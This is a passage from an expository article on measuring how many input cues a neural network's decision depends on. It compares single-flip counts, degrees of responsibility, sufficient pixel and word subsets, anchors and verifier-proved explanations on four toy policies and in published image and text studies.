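# Measuring how many input cues a neural network's decision depends on

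## What it means for a decision to depend on a cue

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a row of a table, into an output, such as a label, a score or a move in a game. Training adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The resulting rule is usually too complicated to work out from the weights, so researchers have to experiment on the network. They try to find out, among other things, how much of the input a given output depends on, which could be a single word or pixel, a handful of them, or thousands.

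A cue is one piece of the input that could affect the output, such as a pixel, a word, a table entry, or a named property like the texture of an animal's coat. A decision is the network's output for one particular input. A policy is the whole rule the network has learned for turning every possible input into a decision. A single decision can depend on fewer cues than the policy does. For example, a network that screens loan applications may reject one applicant because of a single missed payment, while its policy uses income, age and forty other entries across all applicants.

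### Few cues or many

Researchers disagree about how many cues a network's decision typically depends on. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) makes the strongest claim for a small number. In its experiments, several features each predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks relied only on the simplest one. The result held for several types of network, on synthetic data and on images.

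Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave "few" a different meaning. They defined simplicity bias as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input, or a small number of weighted sums of its entries, and found this in networks trained on real images. Because one weighted sum can include every pixel, a network can be simple in this sense and still use all of its cues.

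The opposite expectation, that networks add up many cues, also has a theoretical basis, because a rule that combines everything informative predicts best and training on enough data should find it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) puts the two expectations into one formula. It treats learning as a search for the rule p that minimizes L(p) + N·D(p), where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label because the rule predicts it imperfectly. With little data, L(p) dominates and a crude rule gives the lowest total. As N grows, the bits saved by better predictions come to outweigh the extra bits needed to describe a more complicated rule.

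Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a small watermark, both related to the label. When colour competed with digit shape, networks trained on few examples used colour and networks trained on more examples used shape. When the watermark was the more predictive but more complex cue, reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data, then fell as the networks came to rely on the watermark. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Near those points, though, the networks blended cues, whereas the theory predicted abrupt switches. Marty and colleagues expect more blending in real tasks, where many cues are each partly informative. This evidence suggests that the number of cues a decision depends on varies across networks, so it has to be measured case by case, which requires a definition of dependence.

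### Reading a cue and depending on it

For some decision-makers, the cues are easy to count. If a doctor orders one test at a time and stops when the diagnosis is clear, the count is the number of tests ordered. Some machine-learning systems also acquire features one at a time, so their look-ups can be counted in the same way. *Sequential Cost-Sensitive Feature Acquisition* (2016) describes a decision tree as a procedure that acquires one feature at a time, choosing each based on the values already seen. In dynamic feature selection, the subject of *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026), the system works within a budget, with one component picking the next feature to query and another predicting from the features observed so far.

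An ordinary network receives a fixed set of inputs for every example, and its first layer processes all of them, whether or not they affect the decision. There are therefore no individual look-ups to count, and the number of inputs read is the same for every decision. Checking which inputs have nonzero weights in the first layer does not help either, because later layers can cancel what the first layer passes on.

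Dependence has to be defined by what happens to the output when a cue changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing methods for explaining networks apply this idea by simulating the removal of cues and recording the effect. They define each method by three choices: how it removes cues, which behaviour it measures (such as the predicted probability or the error), and how it summarises the effects of the many possible removals. They trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

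Removing a cue is difficult because most networks cannot accept an input with a part missing. Analysts usually mask the cue instead, replacing its value with a stand-in that mimics its absence. The stand-in comes from a baseline, a reference input or set of reference values that the method compares with the real input. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, names an all-black image as the common baseline for pictures and a vector of zeros for text. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add population averages, samples from the training data and blurred copies of the image. None of these is equivalent to the cue being absent. A network may respond to a black square, for example, and Camburu warns that masked inputs can be unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of scoring cues relies on assumptions, and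 that researchers should report how they defined absence along with the scores.

### Relevance, necessity, sufficiency and share

"How many cues does this decision depend on?" can stand for four questions, and they often have different answers.

In one sense, a decision depends on every cue that can affect the output at all. A cue is relevant to a policy if changing it alone changes the output for at least one input, even if there are billions of inputs. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (Wellens, 2020) uses this definition for functions of on/off variables.

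Another definition is based on which cues are enough to determine the decision. A subset of cues is sufficient if holding it fixed keeps the decision the same when the other cues change. In the weaker version of this definition, the decision only has to stay the same when the analyst masks the other cues with a baseline. In the stronger version, it has to stay the same for every possible combination of their values. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses the stronger version, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for all z, where f is the policy, x is the actual input, S is the subset held fixed, and z is any input that supplies the remaining values. A sufficient subset is minimal if removing any one cue makes it insufficient.

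A set of cues is necessary if removing or changing it alters the decision, and a single cue is necessary if changing it alone can alter the decision. Bassan and colleagues prove that the necessary cues are exactly those that belong to every subset that is sufficient in the stronger reading. If changing one cue can alter the decision, then the other cues together are not sufficient, and neither is any selection from them, so every sufficient subset must contain that cue. If no change in the cue can alter the decision, the other cues are sufficient without it, so some sufficient subset leaves it out.

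Masking can miss a necessary cue because it tests only one replacement value. Suppose a loan policy rejects anyone over 70. Replacing a 40-year-old applicant's age with the average age leaves the decision unchanged, although replacing it with 75 would reverse the decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) addresses this by measuring a feature's degree of necessity as the fraction of attempts in which changing that feature alone changes the output.

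Finally, an attribution gives each cue a score for its share in the output. A cue can get a nonzero score even if it is neither necessary nor part of a minimal sufficient subset, as a toy example from Camburu shows. In it, a model that rates film reviews returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The model rates the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" 0.7.

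"Nice" is sufficient for that rating when the other words are masked, and it is necessary because the rating drops to 0.6 without it. The Shapley value, which averages what each word adds across all selections of the other words, gives "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, because the model would have relied on "good" if "nice" had been missing. Camburu regards both accounts as valid descriptions of the same decision, the first of the word the model used here and the second of what the words contribute across altered versions of the review. Relevance would also include "very", although it does not occur in the review. Under the stronger reading of sufficiency, "nice" is not sufficient, because other words in the remaining positions could form "very good" and raise the rating to 0.9.

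The conflict also occurs outside toy models. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that sufficient and necessary sets often complement each other, with each giving an incomplete account of the model, and that many common explanation methods do not reliably identify either kind.

### Four example policies and the single-flip count

We will check every method in the later sections on four small policies with known rules. Each policy takes nine cues that are either on (1) or off (0) and returns 1 or 0. Real networks make poor test cases because nobody knows in advance how many cues their decisions depend on.

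- ONE-CUE copies cue 1 and ignores the other eight.
- TALLY returns 1 if at least five cues are on.
- ANY-CUE returns 1 if at least one cue is on.
- PARITY returns 1 if the number of cues that are on is odd.

The input always has all nine cues on, and all four policies return 1 for it. A network could implement any of them, and it would read all nine cues in each case.

The simplest way to count the cues a decision depends on is to switch off each cue in turn, leaving the others on, and record whether the decision changes. The number of cues that change the decision is the single-flip count, which Wellens calls the sensitivity of the function at that input. For on/off cues, this is also the number of necessary cues, because flipping a cue is the only way to change it.

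ONE-CUE has a single-flip count of 1 because only cue 1 affects its output. TALLY has a count of 0 because turning off any one cue leaves eight on, and the rule needs only five. ANY-CUE also has a count of 0, since eight cues remain on and the rule needs only one. PARITY has a count of 9 because turning off any one cue leaves an even number on, which changes the output to 0.

TALLY and ANY-CUE both depend on their cues despite the two zeros, since switching off all nine cues changes their outputs from 1 to 0. Single flips miss this dependence because the other eight cues keep the output at 1. Actual networks can have the same property. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives the example of a small network whose two inputs both equal 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so methods that alter one input at a time underestimate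 the importance of both.

Philosophers of causation have studied this problem in voting. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern consider a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so no vote is a cause of the victory under the simple test of whether the outcome would have differed without it. Chockler and Halpern instead count how many other votes would have to switch before this one became decisive. If that number is k, the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In the 11–0 election, five others must switch, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

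The same formula separates TALLY and ANY-CUE, which both have a single-flip count of 0. In TALLY, four other cues must be turned off before a given cue becomes decisive, so each cue has responsibility 1/5. In ANY-CUE, all eight others must be turned off, so each has responsibility 1/9. Every cue in PARITY has responsibility 1, as does cue 1 in ONE-CUE, whose other cues have responsibility 0. A policy that returned 1 for every input would also have a single-flip count of 0, but each cue's responsibility would be 0. A single-flip count of 0 can therefore mean either that the decision ignores its input or that it has more support than it needs, and telling these apart requires changing several cues at once.

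### From one decision to the whole policy

These figures describe a single decision, and other inputs give different counts. When exactly five cues are on, TALLY has a single-flip count of 5, because turning off any one of them brings the total below the threshold. ANY-CUE's count is 0 with every cue on and 9 with every cue off. The table lists the count for the all-on input alongside two figures for the whole policy: the number of relevant cues and the average single-flip count over all 512 possible inputs, which Wellens calls the total influence.

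| Policy | Single-flip count, all cues on | Relevant cues | Average single-flip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONE-CUE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TALLY | 0 | 9 | 2.46 |
| ANY-CUE | 0 | 9 | 0.035 |
| PARITY | 9 | 9 | 9 |

ANY-CUE has nine relevant cues, but several are usually on, so flipping a single cue rarely changes its output. Someone who tested it on random inputs could easily mistake it for a constant function.

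A single decision can have a very large number of different minimal sufficient subsets. Bassan and colleagues prove that a whole policy, in the stronger reading, has only one minimal set of cues that suffices for every input, and that this set consists of the cues that are necessary for at least one input. A cue outside the set never affects a decision. For the example policies, the set contains 1, 9, 9 and 9 cues, the same as the number of relevant cues.

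A policy with many relevant cues cannot have a low single-flip count on every input. Wellens cites a 1983 theorem by Simon: if no input of an on/off policy has a single-flip count above s, the policy has at most s·4^s relevant cues. An on/off policy with a million relevant cues must therefore have at least one input where nine or more single flips each change the decision. The theorem does not show how to find that input, which may be very different from the inputs the network receives in use.

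### The unit of the count

The number of cues a network uses depends on what the analyst counts as one cue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Camburu lists the usual units as tokens (words or pieces of words) for text and superpixels (groups of neighbouring pixels) for images, with user-defined concepts such as curls as another option. "The network uses one cue" may therefore mean that it uses one pixel or one object made of thousands of pixels. Networks that rely exclusively on a single feature, as in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, may still rely on a great many pixels.

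Grouping cues into coarser units can raise or lower the count even when the policy stays the same. Suppose TALLY's nine cues are divided into a block of five and a block of four, and each block is flipped as a whole. The count rises from 0 to 1, because switching off the block of five leaves four cues on and changes the decision. If PARITY's cues are grouped into four pairs and a single, the count falls from 9 to 1, because switching off a pair leaves the total odd.

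Some studies count units that are not in the input. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) applies ideas about human judgment, including the few-cue rule take-the-best, to language models. It equates the number of cues a model integrates with the number of reasoning steps it writes out. These numbers can differ, because a model can write fifteen steps about one word of its prompt or answer in a single step after using the whole prompt.

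## The smallest part of an input that keeps the decision when the rest is masked

The single-flip count comes from switching off one cue at a time. The opposite experiment masks as many cues as possible without changing the decision, then counts the ones left. The remaining cues are a sufficient subset in the weaker sense.

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes how to find such a subset, called a sufficient input subset, for any network using only the network's outputs on altered inputs.

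### How the search works

Let f(x) be the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer for input x. The analyst picks a threshold τ no higher than f(x). A subset S of the cues is sufficient to keep the decision if f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S is the input with every cue outside S masked. Carter and colleagues set τ to 0.7 for handwritten digits.

They mask a cue by replacing it with its average value in the data. Zeros are a common alternative, but in their tests zeros disturbed the predictions more than averages did, which suggests that a zero often carries information. Using values drawn at random from other examples changed the predictions about as much as using the average, but it takes more computation and can give a different answer on each run.

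The search then has four steps:

1. Starting from the whole input, mask each remaining cue on its own and record the confidence.
2. Permanently mask the cue whose loss leaves the confidence highest, and add it to a list.
3. Repeat until every cue is masked.
4. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the cues in reverse order, last removed first, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored cues are the subset.

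The first three steps are known as backward selection. They continue to the end even after the confidence falls below the threshold, because the confidence can recover. On one image of a handwritten 9, it dropped below 0.7 partway through and later rose above 0.7 with fewer pixels left, so stopping at the first drop would have returned a larger subset than necessary.

Sometimes the fully masked input passes the threshold because the network happens to make the same decision on a blank input. The procedure then returns nothing, while *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines the result in this case as the empty set. A count of 0 means that the decision is the network's default.

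### Minimal, but not always the smallest

Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single cue from the set S that the search returns makes the confidence fall below τ. After reaching S, backward selection removed the cue whose loss lowered the confidence least. The confidence still fell below τ, because otherwise the search would have returned the smaller set. Removing any other cue from S lowers the confidence at least as much, so that also takes it below τ.

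When the search ends, we know only that no single remaining cue can be masked without losing the decision. Masking two together might still keep it, and so might a smaller subset that the search never tried. Suppose the decision is kept when confidence is at least 0.9, and the input has four cues. Cue A gives a confidence of 0.90, alone or with one or two of the others. Cues B, C and D together give 0.95, but without A, fewer than three of them give at most 0.5. From the full input, masking A leaves 0.95 and masking any other cue leaves 0.90, so the search masks A. It ends with B, C and D, a count of three, although A alone would have been enough.

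Checking every subset would find the smallest one, but a 32-by-32-pixel image has 2^1024 subsets, which is too many to check. The counts from this kind of search are therefore upper limits. If a search finds a subset of 25 pixels that keeps the decision, then 25 are enough for that network, threshold and baseline, but 20 might also be enough.

### The count for the four example policies

The four example policies output 1 or 0, so any threshold between the two gives the same result. When all nine cues are on and masking sets a cue to zero, the counts are as follows.

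| Policy | Single-flip count | Sufficient subset, rest masked to 0 | Relevant cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONE-CUE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TALLY | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| ANY-CUE | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| PARITY | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The new count separates TALLY from ANY-CUE, which single flips could not do. TALLY needs five cues to reach its threshold, while ANY-CUE needs only one. But ANY-CUE now gets the same count as ONE-CUE, although any of its nine cues could do the job and ONE-CUE has no substitute for cue 1. (The full procedure of Carter and colleagues also repeats the search on the leftover cues to find non-overlapping alternatives, which would tell these two apart.)

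The smallest part for PARITY is one cue, because masking to zero switches cues off and the output is 1 whenever an odd number are on. Masking one of the nine cues leaves eight on, and the output drops to 0. Masking a second leaves seven on, and the output returns to 1. The output keeps alternating until one cue is left, when it is 1 again. When the search rebuilds from the fully masked input, it restores that one cue and stops.

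One cue is enough to keep PARITY's decision as long as the other eight are all at zero. Switching on any one of those eight would reverse the decision. PARITY depends on its cues as much as an on/off policy can, yet this method gives it the same count as a policy that copies a single cue.

### A faster version for large images

For p cues, backward selection runs the network p times in the first round, p − 1 times in the second, and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2 runs. That is 45 runs for nine cues, about 525,000 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and about 4 billion for an image of 299 by 299 pixels.

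*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) replaces the trial removals with a gradient, which estimates how the confidence would change if each pixel's mask were turned up slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this estimate for every pixel. The method then masks the 100 pixels whose removal should reduce the confidence least, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The large image now needs about 900 rounds, and a batch of 32 images takes one or two minutes.

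The shortcut does not guarantee that every pixel in the result is needed. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, but masking is a large one, and a block of 100 may include unneeded pixels. The result is still sufficient, because the last step runs the network on it and checks the confidence.

### Subset sizes in older image classifiers

Carter and colleagues applied the two versions to image classifiers designed in 2015 and 2016, so their figures describe an older generation of networks. They ran the exhaustive search on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as ships and birds. For each of three networks, they took every test image that the network classified with at least 99% confidence (7,829 to 9,048 of the 10,000) and looked for a subset of its pixels that kept the confidence at 99%. The mean subset ranged from 2.2 to 2.5% of the image across the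 three networks, or 22 to 26 pixels.

They also used the gradient version, with a threshold of 90%, on a network called Inception v3 and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The subsets averaged 9.1% of the image, about 8,200 pixels. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. Many of the kept pixels lay near the edges of the picture, outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the outline of the plate and the table behind it.

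These percentages depend on the threshold and on how closely the network's confidence scores match its accuracy. These scores tend to be too high. When Carter and colleagues rescaled them to match accuracy, the mean CIFAR-10 subset grew from 2.4 to 2.9% of the image for one network, from 2.5 to 3.5% for another, and from 2.2 to 8.3% for the third, though only 23 images still reached 99% confidence on the third network.

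Four people tried to classify 100 partly masked CIFAR-10 images. They were right 19.2% of the time when 5% of the pixels remained and 68.2% when half remained, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people looking at intact images. ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets of pixels with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% on whole images and 10% on random subsets of the same size. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning a confident decision based on pixels in which people can see nothing relevant. The human test is small, and it measures what people can recognize from the pixels, not how many pixels the network uses.

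The pixel subsets that were enough for one trained network were also rarely enough for another, even when both were equally accurate on whole images. Other networks classified ResNet18's 5% subsets with only 25.8 to 29.2% accuracy, and the lowest figure came from a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights.

Which pixels were kept depended partly on the search method. One network's kept pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image, but the cluster disappeared when Carter and colleagues broke ties at random. The tie-breaking rule would also determine which cue is kept for PARITY, where all cues tie. The exhaustive and gradient versions of the search kept pixels in different parts of the CIFAR-10 images, though both sets were sufficient.

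Ensembling, or averaging the outputs of several networks, gave larger subsets than the individual networks had. Carter and colleagues suggest that each network responds to a different pattern, so a confident average needs several patterns at once, which would explain the larger subsets.

They also found that misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold they tried. This was unexpected because the networks were less confident on the misclassified images. When confidence starts closer to the threshold, masking fewer pixels should be enough to push it below, so the subset that remains should be larger.

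### Minimal pixel sets in newer architectures

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compares 15 networks from five families on 1,000 ImageNet images. Three of the families, Inception, ResNet and ConvNeXt, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. The other two, ViT and EVA, are transformers, which cut the picture into patches and combine information between them.

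The search tool ReX divides an image into four regions, masks every combination of them with zeros, and records which combinations keep the network's top answer. It assigns each region a degree of responsibility, a quantity that Chockler and Halpern defined for voters, and divides the regions with the highest responsibility into smaller ones. After repeating this 20 times from different random divisions, it restores the pixels from most to least responsible until the top answer returns. The resulting set of pixels is only approximately minimal. ReX sets no confidence threshold, so the network may give the restored answer with little confidence.

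The table shows the mean size of these sets as a percentage of the image, averaged over the three networks in each family.

| Family | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| EVA | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| ViT | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| ResNet | 13.4 | 16.9 |
| Inception | 23.4 | 26.6 |

Kelly and colleagues found the opposite of the earlier study on misclassified images. All 15 networks had larger subsets for the images they got wrong, and the gap was 2.6% of the image's area after allowing for differences between the networks. The two studies differ in their networks, search methods and images, and above all in what they require of a subset. The earlier study used only images that the network classified with high confidence, right or wrong, and required the confidence to stay high. Kelly and colleagues included images on which the network barely preferred its answer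 to the next one. Masking easily changes the network's answer on such images, so it may take more pixels to restore the original one. Neither study tested this explanation, and neither a large nor a small subset is yet a reliable sign of an error.

Inception v3 appears in both studies, with a mean of 9.1% in the first and 23.9% in the second. The second figure is larger even though keeping the top answer is generally easier than keeping 90% confidence. The choice of images may explain some of the difference, since the first study left out the less confident cases. The search method probably matters more, because the gradient version keeps whichever scattered pixels maintain the confidence, while ReX restores pixels in order of a responsibility score built up from whole regions.

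Different networks again kept different pixels. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of pixels with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. A value of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. Between the best networks of the five families, the average coefficient on correctly classified images was between 0.14 and 0.30.

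Kelly and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences in size. The largest networks may have small sets because they overfit, meaning they learned their training images too closely. Alternatively, the differences may reflect how well each network handles masked images, nearly all of which are unlike anything in the training data. Inception may need a quarter of the picture, and EVA only a twentieth, because the zeros that replace masked pixels disrupt Inception's classification but not EVA's. If so, the table ranks networks by their tolerance of masking as much as by the number of cues they use.

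*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) replaces the search with an optimization. It allows each pixel to be partly masked and adjusts all the masks together to find the smallest region that keeps a chosen output close to its original value. Counting the kept pixels then requires a threshold for how much of a pixel must remain.

### Delta debugging

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) takes its search from delta debugging, a procedure programmers use to cut an input that crashes a program down to the part that causes the crash. In *DD-CAM*, the network's top answer takes the place of the crash.

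The procedure removes cues in groups. Suppose the answer depends only on units 2 and 4 of eight. Masking units 1 to 4 changes the answer, but masking 5 to 8 does not, so the search discards 5 to 8 and continues with 1 to 4. Masking either half of those changes the answer, so it moves to single units, discards unit 1 and later unit 3, and stops at units 2 and 4. As with backward selection, no single unit can be dropped from the final set, but a smaller set may exist. With M units, the search takes on the order of M log M tests in favourable cases and M² in the worst. On PARITY it would also return one cue, since it can discard four cues, then two, then two more, without changing the output.

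DD-CAM, however, counts units inside the network rather than pixels. In convolutional networks, these units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where one learned pattern occurs in the image. In transformers, they are the patches as they enter the final block. By that stage, earlier layers have mixed information from across the image into every patch, so five patches may carry information from all over the image. The count is the number of internal units that are enough for the last part of the network to keep the decision, which may be very different from the number of input cues.

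Khadka and colleagues argue that zero is a natural baseline inside the network, where it means that a pattern is absent, whereas a zero in the input is just another colour. They judged the method mainly by its heatmaps. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the heatmaps' overlap with regions marked by radiologists was 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.181 for the best of the seven other methods tested. This supports the claim that the selected units point to relevant places but does not test whether the network uses only those units.

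### Input reduction in text

Researchers working on language had found very small subsets before the image studies. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important remaining word from a sentence until any further removal would change the network's answer. They defined a word's importance as the drop in confidence when it is missing, and estimated it with a gradient. To find shorter results, they followed several removal orders at once. This method, called input reduction, deletes words, so it needs no stand-in value, but the remaining text is often ungrammatical.

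Input sentences shrank to an average of 2.3 words for a network that answered questions about a paragraph, 1.5 words for one that judged whether a sentence followed from another, and 2.3 words for one that answered questions about a picture. For example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

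These averages cover only part of the input. Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or the second sentence, and kept the paragraph, first sentence or picture whole. When the question was cut to "did", the network still had the full paragraph about Tesla, so its decision may have depended on many words in it.

People did much worse on the shortened text. Their score on the paragraph questions, on a 100-point scale with partial credit, fell from 80.6 to 31.7. When they had to choose between a reduced question and one with words removed at random, they chose the reduced question 53.7% of the time.

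Input reduction stops as soon as the output changes, so its count can be much higher than that of the full backward search. For PARITY, removing any cue changes the output, so input reduction would stop immediately and return 9, while the full backward search returns 1. The two methods return the same count for each of the other three policies.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied delta debugging to prompts for six language models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. They started with a 1,749-character prompt containing worked examples of how to translate programming requests into logical formulas. They then deleted as much of it as they could while the model still produced the same formulas for two new requests. On average, they removed 65.3% of the characters, and the shortened prompts ranged from 223 to 1,077 characters.

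The shortened prompts often worked on other models, unlike the pixel subsets. With output randomness turned off, 22 of the 30 pairings of one model's prompt with another model gave output in a valid form, and those 22 matched the expected formulas with 78.1% accuracy on average. Only eight pairings matched perfectly. The shortened prompts kept mostly the labels and formulas of the worked examples, which other models could also use. The shortest prompts transferred worst, and Alfageeh and colleagues suggest that heavy trimming leaves text suited to one model's behavior. These results come from one prompt and one task, so they don't show how far prompts in general can shrink.

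### What a small subset shows about the original decision

A small subset that keeps the decision shows that those cues can be enough, but the network may still have used the others when nothing was masked.

The part that is kept can contain far fewer cues than the decision depends on. Carter and colleagues show that when a policy adds up its cues, their search keeps the largest contributions in favour of the decision, as many as the threshold requires, and never keeps a cue that counts against it. Suppose such a policy has 100 cues, 60 of them adding 1 and 40 subtracting 1, and a masked cue contributes nothing. The total is 20. If the decision requires at least 10, the search returns ten cues, although all 100 went into the total, including the 40 that lowered it from 60.

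A more serious problem is that the search can also find subsets for labels the network did not choose. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) ran the gradient search on four random ImageNet photographs, looking for pixels that would support five randomly chosen labels, such as "shovel" and "gibbon". For every photograph and label, it found a subset that the network assigned to that label with more than 90% confidence. Those subsets cannot explain the network's decision about the whole photograph. With so many possible subsets, a search can assemble a pattern that triggers almost any answer, and the subsets it finds for the label the network did choose may be such patterns too. The test covers only 20 cases and one type of network, but a few counterexamples are enough to show that finding a subset is not evidence of what the network used to classify the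 whole photograph.

Carter and colleagues regard their subsets as real evidence in the image because the kept pixels have their original values and new networks trained on those pixels alone classify well. The training result is itself hard to interpret. Even if the pixels do carry real information about the class, the original network may also have used much other information.

Feng and colleagues attribute the short sentences to overconfidence. The networks were never trained to be uncertain about fragments, so they stay confident when nearly all the words are gone. Feng and colleagues then trained the networks further to be uncertain on the reduced sentences while still answering the full ones. On the paragraph questions, the average reduced length rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, while accuracy on full questions went from 77.4 to 78.0%. The extra training may have changed which words the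 network used in full questions, which accuracy alone cannot rule out. Still, the reduced length more than doubled with almost no change in accuracy, which suggests that much of the original figure reflected how the network handled fragments.

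## Anchors and proved explanations: subsets that hold while other cues vary

Masking gave PARITY a count of 1, although switching on any one of the masked cues would have reversed the decision. A stricter test holds the subset fixed and lets the other cues take many different values. The test can require the decision to stay the same for most of those values, as the anchors method does, or for all of them, which takes a proof.

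### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the decision whenever the rule applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the method in *Anchors*. In their example, a network rates the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad". If those two words stay and random words replace the others, the network almost always gives a positive rating.

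The precision of a rule A is the share of altered inputs for which the decision stays the same:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from D(z | A)

Here f is the policy, x is the actual input, and D is the perturbation distribution, from which altered inputs are drawn. Precision is measured only on altered inputs that satisfy the rule. A rule is an anchor if it is true of x and its precision reaches a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 95%. A rule's coverage is the share of all inputs from D that satisfy it.

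Ribeiro and colleagues vary the cues outside the rule differently for each kind of data. For text, they replace words with others of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar uses. For tables, they keep the entries named in the rule and take the rest from real rows. For images, they lay another picture over the regions outside the rule, and they concede that the results look unrealistic.

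For tabular data, the conditions are often ranges. In a loan model built from decision trees, a credit score of 649 or lower was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. The Alan Turing Institute lists the need to cut continuous cues into ranges as a limitation of anchors, because the cut-offs can be arbitrary. Ranges also affect the count. "Credit score of 649 or lower" is one condition that holds for many applicants, while a subset that fixes the score at its exact value holds for very few.

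The search for an anchor starts from the empty rule, which applies to every input. In each round, it extends the current rules by one condition and estimates the precision of each new rule from samples. It takes most of its samples from the rules hardest to tell apart, then keeps the best ten for the next round. Among the rules that very probably reach 95% precision, it returns the one with the highest coverage. Adding a condition never raises coverage, so the result tends to be short, but a shorter anchor may exist.

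For a small neural network on three tabular datasets, the anchors averaged 93.4 to 96.7% precision on new data and 1.1 to 16.6% coverage, so each anchor described only a small part of the network's behavior.

The length of an anchor also depends on how close the input is to the decision boundary. In one example, a model predicted with only 57% probability that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The anchor needed nine of the person's twelve entries, because almost any change reversed the prediction. Another high-income prediction on the same dataset had an anchor with three conditions: living in the United States, being married and working more than 45 hours a week.

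A very short anchor can show that a network uses little of its input. One network that answers questions about pictures answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the single word "What". The network also answered "dog" when asked about a floor. The picture stayed the same throughout, so the count of one cue covers only the words of the question.

A precision of 95% allows exceptions, and these may all involve the same cue. Under the loan policy that rejects anyone over 70, an anchor for a younger applicant can omit age if only 4% of the sampled applicants are over 70, even though age alone decides the outcome for that 4%.

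### Subsets proved sufficient for every completion

Subsets proved sufficient are sufficient in the stronger sense, because the decision holds for every completion, meaning every way of filling in the other cues. Researchers also call these subsets abductive explanations or prime implicants (a term from logic), usually when no cue can be dropped.

A common variant considers only completions within a radius ε of the actual input. In the studies below, this means that each cue outside the subset can change by at most ε.

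Sampling cannot establish either version, because a single missed completion can break the guarantee. Researchers instead use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given region. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs and scores two classes. On the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network chooses class 2.

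Suppose we fix the second and third inputs at 1 and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier carries this range through the network layer by layer, computing the lowest and highest values each unit can reach. It finds that class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 scores higher for every value of the first input, so the other two inputs are sufficient.

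The usual search for a small subset calls the verifier repeatedly:

1. Fix every cue at its actual value.
2. Release one cue, and ask the verifier whether the decision holds for every completion of the cues released so far.
3. If it does, leave the cue free. If it does not, or the verifier cannot tell, fix the cue again permanently.
4. Repeat until every cue has had one turn.

One pass over the cues is enough because releasing more cues only adds completions, so a cue that could not be released earlier cannot be released later. For the same reason, if no single cue can be dropped from the final subset, no group of cues can be dropped, which does not hold for subsets found by masking.

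As with masking, the final subset is minimal but not always the smallest, and it can depend on the order in which the loop tries the cues. Suppose a policy returns 1 if cue A is on or if B, C and D are all on, and the input has all four on. If the loop tries A first, it releases A and keeps B, C and D, for a count of 3. If it tries the others first, it releases them and keeps only A, for a count of 1.

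Verifier failures also raise the count. When the verifier runs out of time or its ranges are too wide, the loop keeps a cue that it might otherwise have released. The reported sizes are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest subset, as they were for masking.

### The counts for the example policies

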